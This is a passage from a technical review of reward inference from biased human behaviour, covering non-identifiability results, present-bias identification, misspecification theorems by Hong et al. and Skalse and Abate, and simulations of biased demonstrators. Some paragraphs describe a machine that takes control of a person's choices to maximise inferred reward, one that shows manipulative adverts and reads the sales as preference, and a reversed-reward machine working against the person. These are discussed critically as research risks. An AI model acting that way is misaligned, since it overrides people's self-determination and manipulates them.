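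Critics object that all this shows only that the reasonable explanation is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If behaviour comes from something like goals and flawed planning, that shortest program might use the reasonable explanation, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. A description can also contain more information without being longer. "Square each whole number" is shorter than a list of the first thousand squares, and it also gives the next one. The objection is sound, and the conjecture may be false, since nobody knows the shortest program for a human being's behaviour.

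Even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, Occam's razor still couldn't reliably pick it out, because its reversed version would be about as simple. A program that searches for the smallest number is as short as one that searches for the largest, and flipping the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make the list longer. A machine that adopted the reversed reward would work against the person.

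Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. This would penalise the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, but only if the planner has to recompute the person's choice for every action it considers. A planner that can read the reward function's program can avoid the penalty by finding the policy inside it and running that once. Banning the known degenerate pairs by name would still leave hybrids, in which the planner ignores the reward in some situations and acts to get the reward for copying the person in the rest.

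### Why better prediction does not help

Two years before that proof, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Christiano assumed an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem was to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considered even this wide open.

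A model that perfectly predicts someone's choices only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine must distinguish the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to drop. Predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a model, doesn't show which is which. For this reason, Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

Asking the person is of limited help, because the table already contains their answer to every possible question. When the answer and the action conflict, the observer still has to decide which to believe. Progress in cognitive science might not settle the matter either. Christiano thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined. He guessed that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants to infer.

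How much this matters depends on the task. People driving somewhere mostly do what serves their purpose, so a crude error model is good enough. Christiano expected the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company, where the machine would be useful mainly for making better decisions than people.

### Procrastination or a busy week

The planners in the proof are deliberately absurd, which raises the question of whether a sensible restriction on the human model would remove the problem. The economists Heidhues and Strack (2021) examine a restricted case in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. They ask whether an observer can detect short-sightedness from the day on which people complete a task. The people in their model may have present bias, a form of short-sightedness that multiplies the value of everything after today by one extra factor, such as 0.8. How hard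 the task is also varies at random from day to day, so a patient person may put it off in the hope of an easier day.

In an example from Heidhues and Strack, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. For one, who has no present bias, the chore of paying has a median burden of 2.7. The other has a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a median burden of 1.6, and the burden varies more from day to day. Their chances of paying on a given day never differ by more than half a percentage point, and both have a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid. A rush at the deadline is therefore not evidence of procrastination. More generally, Heidhues and Strack prove that if the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily payoffs reproduces the data exactly.

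Assuming a particular distribution gives an answer, but the answer depends on the assumption. Heidhues and Strack take a person with no present bias, so that the true factor is 1, and fit the model with the wrong family of distributions but the right mean and variance. A normal distribution gives an estimate of 0.82, a Laplace distribution about 0.63 and an extreme value distribution about 0.56. Extreme value noise is a common choice in economics. Adding it to the payoff of each option produces the same choice formula as the Boltzmann-rational model, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains.

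Adding more deadlines does little to separate present bias from forgetting. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulate a task with penalties after 20, 40 and 60 days. Present bias at first lowers the chance of acting on each day, but a modest change in the assumed costs almost cancels the difference. Enough data could in principle distinguish the two explanations here, because the cost distribution has only two adjustable numbers, but Heffetz and colleagues judge the remaining difference too small to use in practice.

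An observer can learn more about present bias by also finding out, each day, what the person would pay to have somebody else take over the task. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of such data reveal almost nothing about the bias, but twenty days allow a close estimate if the observer already knows the person's long-run discount factor.

### When the human model is right

Skalse and Abate assume an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how a person discounts the future, how reliably they choose, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Even then, the person's behaviour doesn't determine which policy would be best for someone who discounts the future differently.

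They define three human models by putting the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners of the gym example into the Boltzmann formula, with a reward t steps away weighted by d(t). The naive person's Q includes the value of the plan that is best by today's weights. The sophisticated person's Q includes the value of what they will actually do later, with an even split between actions that tie. The resolute person counts every delay from the start, so their choice can depend on when they arrive. Suppose a state offers 2 at once or 3 a step later, and d(t) = 1/(1 + t). A resolute person who starts there prefers the 2, since the 3 is worth only 1.5. If they arrive after two steps, the 2 is worth 0.67 and the 3 is worth 0.75, so they prefer to wait. The naive and sophisticated people prefer the 2 in both cases.

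Some ambiguity exists even when discounting is exponential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts an equivalent amount on the next step. If the machine discounts as the person does, the two cancel, so shaping does not change which policy is best.

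Changes to the rewards that cancel under a person's weights no longer cancel when the machine should use other weights. For example, a person with weights 1/(1 + t) and β = 1 chooses between 4 now and 10 in five steps, so the late reward counts for a sixth of its size. If we add x to the early reward and 6x to the late one, the person values both options x more, and their choices stay the same. With γ = 0.95, however, the late option gains 4.64x, while the early one still gains x.

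| x | Early reward | Late reward | Person takes the early reward | Value of waiting at γ = 0.95 | Best choice at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 91% | 7.74 | Wait |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 91% | 17.02 | Wait |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 91% | 0.77 | Take the early reward |

The observer knows the person's discounting perfectly and still can't tell whether waiting is best.

Skalse and Abate use a choice of this kind in their first proof. It shows that unless the person's weights equal γᵗ at every delay that can occur, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, another one produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under γ. Their second theorem covers nearly all environments, provided the weight after one step, d(1), differs from γ. Its proof adds x to the reward for entering a state that the person's actions can influence, then subtracts x/d(1) on the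 next step. For a person with d(1) = 0.5, the subtraction is 2x, which counts as x in advance, so the change makes no difference to them. At γ = 0.95 it counts as 1.9x, a net change of −0.9x, and a large enough x (positive or negative) changes which policy is best. The same problem arises without hyperbolic discounting, for example when a person has a constant γ of 0.7 and the true objective has γ = 0.95.

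Both theorems guarantee that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible, and some rivals need enormous rewards. The theorems also concern a single environment, whose episodes must end within a set number of steps because hyperbolic weights over an endless future add up to infinity. Seeing the same rewards at another delay could eliminate some rivals. If the late reward in the table were one step away, a person with rewards of 4 and 10 would wait 73% of the time, and one with rewards of 2.5 and 1 would wait only 12%. More environments can therefore help an observer who knows the human model, but not one who knows nothing about it.

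### When impatience is a mistake

The earlier examples assumed that the true objective has γ = 0.95. We don't know a real person's true γ, and steep discounting can be sensible. Suppose a person's true γ is 0.95, but at every step there is a 26% chance that the late reward will fall through. The right discount factor for that person is 0.95 × 0.74, or about 0.7. They behave exactly like the short-sighted person in the examples, but a machine that "corrected" them would fail to account for a risk they had judged accurately.

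Other people may prefer to have things sooner. Someone who discounts at a constant γ of 0.7 never abandons a plan, so their choices show no inner conflict, and an observer who calls them myopic is judging them by an outside standard. Extremal bias is ambiguous in the same way. A person who picks a holiday with one glorious day over a holiday with seven pleasant ones may be neglecting duration, or may care most about glorious days.

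Reversals are better evidence of bias. A person who buys a gym membership and then doesn't go has acted against their earlier judgement, and there are good reasons to trust that judgement over the later one. They made it when both the effort and the benefit were still far off, so neither got extra weight for being immediate. People also go out of their way to restrict their own later choices, as when a traveller takes a detour to avoid a donut shop, which suggests that they would welcome having the bias corrected.

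But the person who plans the exercise isn't the one who has to do it. People may underrate effort from a distance, just as they overrate it up close, and Skalse and Abate note that once preferences reverse, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Reflective judgements are also unstable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. A defender of correction can reply that this instability matters most in close cases. Someone who asks the local shop every morning not to sell them cigarettes, then begs for a packet every evening, has made it fairly clear that they want others to respect the morning request.

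The charge of paternalism concerns what a machine does with such a conclusion. When the person in the running example chooses for themselves, they take the early reward 91% of the time and get 4.3 on average, measured with γ = 0.95. A machine that removed the early option would raise that average to 7.74. Mindermann and Armstrong show that whenever a person falls short of the best policy for the inferred reward function, a machine that maximises that function gets more reward by taking control of the person's behaviour, if it can. They admit that their formalism has no term for self-determination. Their definition of overriding someone's preferences even includes failing to make the person perfectly rational.

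One reply is that taking choices at face value is not neutral. In the example, it leads the machine to value the late reward at 2.2 and so to supply early rewards indefinitely. It can also reward manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the resulting sales that they really like the products. A second reply is that what a machine infers is separate from what it may do. It could conclude that waiting is better and only say so, or offer the person a way to commit in advance. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay proposes that where preferences are unclear, a machine should default to preserving the person's agency, even at some predictable loss.

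This answers much of the charge, but it adds another quantity to estimate. In the example, the person should keep the choice if having it is worth more to them than the 3.4 they lose by it. Their choices between the two rewards don't reveal how much having the choice is worth to them.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a roughly rational choice.

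Knowing the rewards on some tasks can help separate a bias from a preference. In chess, an example from Rawat and Rust, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so an observer can learn something about how a player plans from the player's blunders. The same can work for discounting. Suppose the observer knows that a person is choosing between 4 now and 10 in five steps, and that β = 1. If the person takes the early reward 91% of the time, the weight w on the late reward must satisfy 4 − 10w = 2.32, so w is about 0.17. Suppose the person then chooses between 4 now and an unknown reward at the same delay, and takes the 4 only 73% of the time. With w = 0.17, the unknown reward is about 18, whereas an observer who assumed γ = 0.95 would infer 3.9 and wrongly prefer the early reward. The calculation assumes that the person discounts in the same way on both tasks, but someone may be more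 patient with points in an experiment than with cake.

Near-rationality, the assumption that people mostly do what is good for them, rules out the reversed rewards and the planner that ignores reward. It helps less with bias. When a person keeps taking the early reward, the explanation closest to rationality is that the late reward is worth only 2.2 to them, so the assumption alone favours reading a bias as a preference. It has to be combined with something else, such as some tasks with known rewards or a limited list of the biases people might have.

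Stated preferences can supply the missing information. If the person says that the late reward is worth 10 to them, the observer can attribute the hasty choices to discounting. This assumes that people speak more accurately than they act, which is plausible for someone who regrets skipping the gym and less so for someone who wants to sound disciplined. Even a rough answer may be enough. If the person says only that the late reward is larger than the early one, the observer can rule out the row in the table of rival reward functions in which waiting is wrong.

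A more distant possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, although the rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer could read in her code whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents winning.

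## How much a slightly wrong model of the human can matter

Suppose an observer has found enough such assumptions to settle on a human model, and the model is nearly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that the inferred reward function will usually be nearly right as well. Skalse and Abate argue that it is not guaranteed to be, because a very slight error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward function. Both groups support their claims with theorems, so the disagreement must come from what they assume about the reward function and how they measure the error.

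### An error in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a few numbers, its parameters. The observer chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed human model. The reward error is the squared distance between these parameters and the true ones. The model error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the following quantity and averages it over the actions the person really takes:

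log(the person's probability of the action / the model's probability of it)

If a person picks one of two options 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.02. The divergence is zero when the model is exact, and large when the person often makes choices to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, as when a driver can press a pedal to any depth. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every state, but who leads the observer to a reward error of more than half the largest possible.

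In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end of the range gives more reward. An observer sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0. The person is about a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1, but only when θ is close to 0. The model is right about nearly all other numbers, so narrowing the interval can make its average error arbitrarily small.

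The theorem also requires every recorded action to be the person's single most likely one, so the observer can't attribute the wrong inference to a freak choice. But if the interval is a trillionth wide, the model error is about 0.011, and the person picks a number inside the interval only about once in 1,700 choices. A longer record would consist almost entirely of other numbers, which would point to the right θ. The proof depends on the bias falling on exactly the actions the observer recorded, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

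### When small errors stay small

To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity. This means that, for any given state and action, a plot of the logarithm of the action's probability against a reward parameter bends downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once a rising reward has started to make an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

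Hong and colleagues themselves give a three-by-three grid in which this harmless-sounding assumption fails. As one reward in the grid rises from 0 to 10, going up is the best move below 4 and from 6 onwards, but not in between. A person who usually makes the best move would therefore go up less often once the reward reaches 4, and more often again once it reaches 6.

Given log-concavity, and assuming that only one setting of the parameters fits best, they prove that

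average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

The model error here is measured only in the states the person visits and only under the true reward function. For small errors, the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference in probabilities, so the upper bound on the reward error is roughly proportional to the difference itself. Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the reward error can rise for a while even as its upper bound falls.

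The theorem's bound on the squared reward error depends on c, which is small when the person's choices hardly respond to the reward. The person in the earlier example chooses with γ = 0.7 between 4 now and 10 in five steps. The observer assumes γ = 0.95, knows the early reward, and considers late rewards from 0 to 10. Over that whole range the person nearly always takes the early reward, so c is only 0.0005. The model error is 3.1, which gives a bound of about 12,500. The actual squared error is 61, and it can't exceed 100 for late rewards in that range.

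For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also limit the model error itself:

model error ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ_observer − γ_person| / ((1 − γ_observer) · (1 − γ_person))

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size a reward can have. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, the limit is

2 · 4 · 1 · 0.25 / (0.05 · 0.3) ≈ 133

This bound excludes nobody, because with these numbers the observer's model never gives an action a probability below about e⁻⁴¹, so no person could produce a model error above about 41. The formula guarantees an error as small as the 0.02 in the 60% example only if the two discount factors differ by no more than about six millionths. The result shows that the model error vanishes as the two discount factors converge, but it gives no useful estimate of the error's size.

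### Grids, a lunar lander and ten players

Because the limits are so loose, the practical case for optimism depends on experiments. Hong and colleagues built three 8-by-4 grids, each with lava to avoid, a goal worth 3 and a closer waypoint worth 1. A walker who enters the waypoint stays there. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. With the true γ of 0.98, the goal is the better destination. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal.

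A short-sighted walker settles for the waypoint, so the observer underestimates the goal's value. When Hong and colleagues lowered the walker's γ, the model error grew, and the reward error grew less than proportionally. They found the same pattern for walkers who underestimated the risk of slipping. These results call for some caution because the observer considered only goal values between 1 and 4. This capped the squared error at 4 however short-sighted the walker was, and such a cap can by itself make the reward error grow more slowly.

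Hong and colleagues then tested Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning the game. Larger errors in the model of the player again came with larger errors in the inferred reward, without any sudden jump. They did not test short-sighted players in this game.

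To include real biases, they recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The people often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. This cloned policy then served as the human. The observer's model followed the clone with probability α and a near-optimal player otherwise. Both errors fell as α rose.

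Blending guarantees part of that result. The blend gives every action at least α times the probability that the clone gives it, so the model error can't exceed ln(1/α), which is 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. At α = 1 the model and the simulated human are the same policy, so there is no model error. Both errors therefore had to end low, whatever the ten people had done. The test could still have found an intermediate α at which a small model error caused a large error in the inferred reward, but it found none.

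Real human models don't improve along a straight line towards the truth. A researcher might correct for misjudged gravity but not for slow reactions, or remove one error that had been offsetting another. And an observer who already had the clone would have no reason to blend it with anything. Hong and colleagues also ran the test the other way round, with a fixed near-optimal model and a simulated human whose behaviour shifted gradually towards the clone's. The two errors again rose and fell together.

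### Why a nearly correct discount factor is not enough

Skalse and Abate's argument turns on potential shaping, the bonuses and matching deductions that leave a person's behaviour unchanged. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Later steps cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the person does.

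If the shaping uses γ₁ but the true objective has γ₂, each step leaves a residue of

(γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′)

If the two discount factors are 0.94 and 0.95, the residue is only 1% of the potential. But the potential can be arbitrarily large, because it doesn't affect the behaviour of a person with discount factor γ₁. A large enough potential makes the residue outweigh all the original rewards.

For example, suppose the true γ is 0.95 and people act with γ = 0.94. The table gives the advantage of the later option, which is five steps away, in three choices about money.

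| Choice | Advantage of the later option at γ = 0.94 | Advantage of the later option at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive 4 now or 10 later | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Pay 69.4 now or 90 later | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Pay 729.9 now or 990 later | 3.3 | −36.1 |

With β = 1, people facing any of these choices take the later option about 97% of the time. They are right to do so in the first case, but in the others they should pay at once, and in the last each delay costs them 36. An observer who sees the behaviour but not the amounts can't tell the three cases apart, so any reward function the observer infers will be wrong for somebody. The difference between 0.94 and 0.95 changes the weight on the later amount by about 5%. That hardly affects a choice between 4 and 10, but it decides the choice when two large amounts nearly balance, as they may for someone choosing how to repay a big debt.

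Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorem shows that if the observer's discount factor γ differs even slightly from the person's, the observer has no guarantee of doing better than with a reward function unrelated to the true one. This holds in any environment where actions make some difference. In their 2023 paper, they had proved only that a wrong γ can prevent the observer from finding exactly the right policy, and had presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to a nearly correct ranking. The 2024 theorem applies to every human model that shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality and the Boltzmann-rational model. The result on non-exponential discounting relies on the same failure to cancel, even though the observer there knows exactly how the person discounts.

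### Which errors the usual model tolerates

"Unrelated" has a precise meaning here. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions with a STARC metric, which depends on how the reward functions rank policies and not on the particular numbers in them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, take the one with the smallest numbers.
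2. Rescale it to length 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The largest share of achievable reward that a machine could lose by acting on the wrong reward function lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

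Now let f be the human model that the observer assumes, and g the rule that the person really follows. Skalse and Abate say that f tolerates g, up to an error of ε, if four conditions hold:

- Any reward function that the observer could infer from the person's behaviour is within ε of the true one.
- The same would be true if the person really followed f.
- The observer never sees behaviour that f can't explain.
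- f and g are not the same rule.

They then prove that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates g only if g amounts to a small change in the reward function. Whatever reward function the person has, they must behave exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts the permitted change at about 2ε, relative to the size of the reward function after the first step of the metric. The earlier paper gave ε, apparently because the calculation left out the halving in the third step.

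Recovering only the best policy is easier than recovering the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that inference with the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the best policy whenever, in every state, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Within those limits, the person's mistakes can follow any pattern, however systematic. Myopia violates the second condition because, for some reward functions, the person takes the short-sighted action most often. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no mistakes.

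The 2024 paper also considers arbitrary small changes in behaviour, such as the errors that come from estimating a policy from limited data. No continuous human model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, guarantees a good result here. For example, two people with exactly opposite preferences who barely care about the outcome will both choose almost at random. Their behaviour is almost the same, but the distance between their reward functions is 1. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make the numbers large again without affecting what people do. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the metric rescales every reward function to the same length, so reversing a preference that hardly matters counts as the worst possible error.

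Mistaken beliefs about the odds are as troublesome as a wrong γ. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a step to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal. The average is 1 in both cases, so people who know the odds behave identically under either function. If steps always went straight, only the first function would favour going right. Hong and colleagues prove a limit for this kind of error too, proportional to the error in the odds.

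### Why the verdicts differ

The two sets of theorems are consistent. A single choice with γ = 0.94 for the person and 0.95 for the observer can lead to either conclusion, depending on what the observer already knows and what counts as an error.

If the observer knows that the early reward is 4, it infers a late reward of 9.5 instead of 10. The small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward, as Hong and colleagues predict. Their grids also have one unknown number, with everything else fixed. If the observer knows neither reward, the true amounts could be those in any row of the table. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so they have to include the large debts. They acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance. In the extreme case where only one step in the environment gives any reward, γ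 doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong value of γ does no harm.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one setting of the parameters fits the behaviour best. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but call the question of uniqueness "orthogonal" to the effects of a wrong human model. But the two are connected when γ is wrong. A 1% residue can grow without limit because shaping can be added without changing behaviour, and assuming a unique best fit rules this out. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption.

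The choice of distance matters even when the observer has only one number to infer. Suppose the early reward is 4 and the late one is truly worth 5.3. At γ = 0.95, the late reward has a discounted value of 4.1, so waiting is better. The person, with γ = 0.94, usually takes the early reward, and the observer infers that the late one is worth 5.03. The squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is only 0.07, but the STARC distance is 1 because the order of the two options has reversed. A machine that acts on this inference loses 0.1 in discounted value. The parameter distance better reflects this small loss, while the STARC distance reflects the fact that the machine makes the wrong choice every time.

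The distance between two reward functions' parameters can be a misleading measure of how much they disagree. Doubling every reward may move the parameters a long way without changing any rankings. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are close together, yet they disagree about every ranking. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance partly because they wanted a result that didn't depend on where a machine would use the reward. They concede that some environments would amplify even a small disagreement, so their theorem doesn't limit how badly the machine might perform in a new environment.

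Finally, Hong and colleagues average over the data that a given person would produce, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. As a compromise, Skalse and Abate suggest a guarantee that covers only a restricted set of reward functions, which very probably includes the true one. If the observer considers only reward functions in that set, the guarantee holds with the same high probability.

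The better theory to use therefore depends on the task. An engineer who knows most of a robot's objective and wants to learn one or two weights from demonstrations is in a situation close to the one Hong and colleagues describe, and can expect a slightly better human model to help. An observer who wants to learn what a person values, with few limits on the answer, is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe. Neither theory gives much reason for confidence when the bias is large. With γ = 0.7 and a known early reward, the unique answer for the late reward was still 2.2 instead of 10.

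### Attempts to narrow the gap

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the optimistic results to a person who acts on a reward function slightly different from the true one. If the same nearby reward function explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the person does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers cases where the person is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and cases where the assumed β is wrong.

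If an observer's model of a person leaves out myopia, the observer will underestimate delayed rewards, and more so the longer the person has to wait for them. No single reward function will then explain the person's behaviour in environments with different delays. This mismatch might at least reveal that the model is wrong, which behaviour in one environment can't do.

Observing behaviour in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity that shaping creates. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that such observations can guarantee a reward that transfers to new environments, even if they don't determine the reward function completely. The environments' transition matrices, the tables of probabilities for moving between states, have to be linearly independent. The proof concerns what the data can determine and doesn't cover what happens when the model of the human is wrong.

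Another approach fixes some rewards in advance, which removes the freedom to add shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the use of an anchor action, whose reward the observer sets so that only one reward function fits. If the anchor's value is correct, this is the favourable case again, where a late reward of 10 is inferred as 9.5. If the value is only a convention, the inferred reward function is unique but may be wrong. Suppose the observer sets the reward of the early option to 0 when the person in fact has to pay 69.4. The late option then appears to be a reward of 4.3, so the machine waits, although paying at once would be cheaper.

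*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed. It infers rewards from someone who is still learning a task and assumes less about that person than noisy optimality. Hong and colleagues had examined half-trained players only in simulation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) is more pessimistic, citing both Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate as evidence that inference can be "highly brittle" when the human model is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learning to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without specifying a human model.

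### When the person has fewer options than the observer thinks

A human model also includes a choice set, the options the person could have picked. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

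Some errors of this kind do no harm on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Swapping the sets turns any loss from the mistake into an equal gain, so the expected loss is zero. Freedman and colleagues confirmed this symmetry in simulations on four grids with lava. When both sets contained the best option, a robot that assumed too few options lost 0.04 on average compared with one that knew the person's real options, and a robot that assumed too many gained 0.04. Individual results varied widely.

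The worst results came when the person's set of options and the robot's set each contained options that the other lacked, and the person had overlooked the best one. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. In such cases the person's choice may be the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulation, the person had to pick the better of two bad routes through lava. The robot's set also included shorter and safer routes, so the robot inferred that the person preferred lava and longer routes.

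Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should overestimate rather than underestimate the set of options a person considered, because the set will then usually include something worse than what the person chose. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus a better one the person had missed, the average loss was still 0.23.

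## Simulations in which the bias is known

Theorems about misspecification show how bad an inference can be, but not how bad it usually is. To measure that, Chan et al. and Ghosal et al. simulated people with known reward functions and biases. Both found that ignoring a bias harms the inference. Chan et al. also found that an observer who knows about a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

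### Sixty-four candidate reward functions

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action leads to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the ten states give a reward when the person leaves them, and each of these rewards can take four values, so there are 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watches 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculates the exact probability of every candidate. Because the calculation is exact, a poor result must come from the behaviour or from the observer's model of the person.

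In the first experiments, the observer knows both the type of bias and its strength. For every type except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour gave a lower log loss than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. The advantage grew with the number of steps. Optimism with a strength of 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and ordinary Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading here, because a person with n = 0.1 underestimates their control. A power of 0.1 pulls probabilities together, so that chances of 90% and 10% feel like 55% and 45%.

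Many other settings made inference worse, especially the most extreme ones. Chan and colleagues compared the types of bias at their best strengths, which they chose after seeing the results. Their test used hundreds of thousands of simulated records, so even a tiny difference would have been statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that some biases can improve inference at some strengths, but not that a typical bias does.

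### Why mistakes can be informative

The icy grid shows how this can happen. Each of its two reward squares is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. Suppose one square is worth 4 and the observer wants to know whether the other is worth 1 or 0. A rational person makes a detour around a hole to reach the 4 in either case, so the observer can't tell. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the other square only if it is worth 1. An optimist's behaviour can also be informative. Beside a hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

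A choice between 4 now and a larger reward in five steps works in the same way. Someone with γ = 0.95 who makes no random errors waits if the late reward is above 5.2, and someone with γ = 0.7 waits only if it is above 23.8. If the late reward could be 6, 10, 20 or 30, the patient person always waits, so only the short-sighted person's choice is informative, and it shows whether the reward is 30. If the late reward could be 3, 6, 10 or 20, the short-sighted person never waits, so only the patient person's choice is informative, and it shows whether the reward is 3. A bias changes the point at which behaviour switches, and this makes choices more informative only if the new point divides the plausible rewards more evenly.

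Chan and colleagues express this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward function θ:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the observer's human model is correct, the second term is the lowest average log loss that any inference from the policy can achieve.

An irrational person's behavior can reveal everything about their reward function in a case where a rational person's reveals nothing. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so the mutual information between θ and their policy is zero. A planner that numbered every possible policy and followed policy number θ would reveal θ completely. Nobody behaves like that, but Boltzmann noise is more natural and also reveals θ completely. With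 β = 1, a person takes the better action 73% of the time if θ = 1, 88% if θ = 2 and 95% if θ = 3, so each value of θ produces a different policy.

The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, which would take unlimited data. If θ is 9, the person makes a mistake about once in 8,100 choices, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000. An observer would need to watch tens of thousands of choices to tell the two values apart.

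The observer needs θ because the machine may have to act in a new environment. In the old one, copying a rational person would already give the best behaviour. Suppose that in the new environment, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The risk is worth taking only if θ is at least 3, and the observer can't tell whether it is from the rational person's behaviour in the old environment.

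Changing the environment is another way to get this information. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relates the number of demonstrations an observer needs to how strongly the person's policy responds to changes in the reward. If the policy doesn't respond to some part of the reward, no number of demonstrations will reveal that part. The paper's algorithm requests demonstrations in the environments where they are expected to be most informative, and it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. It assumes Boltzmann noise but doesn't require the person to be short-sighted.

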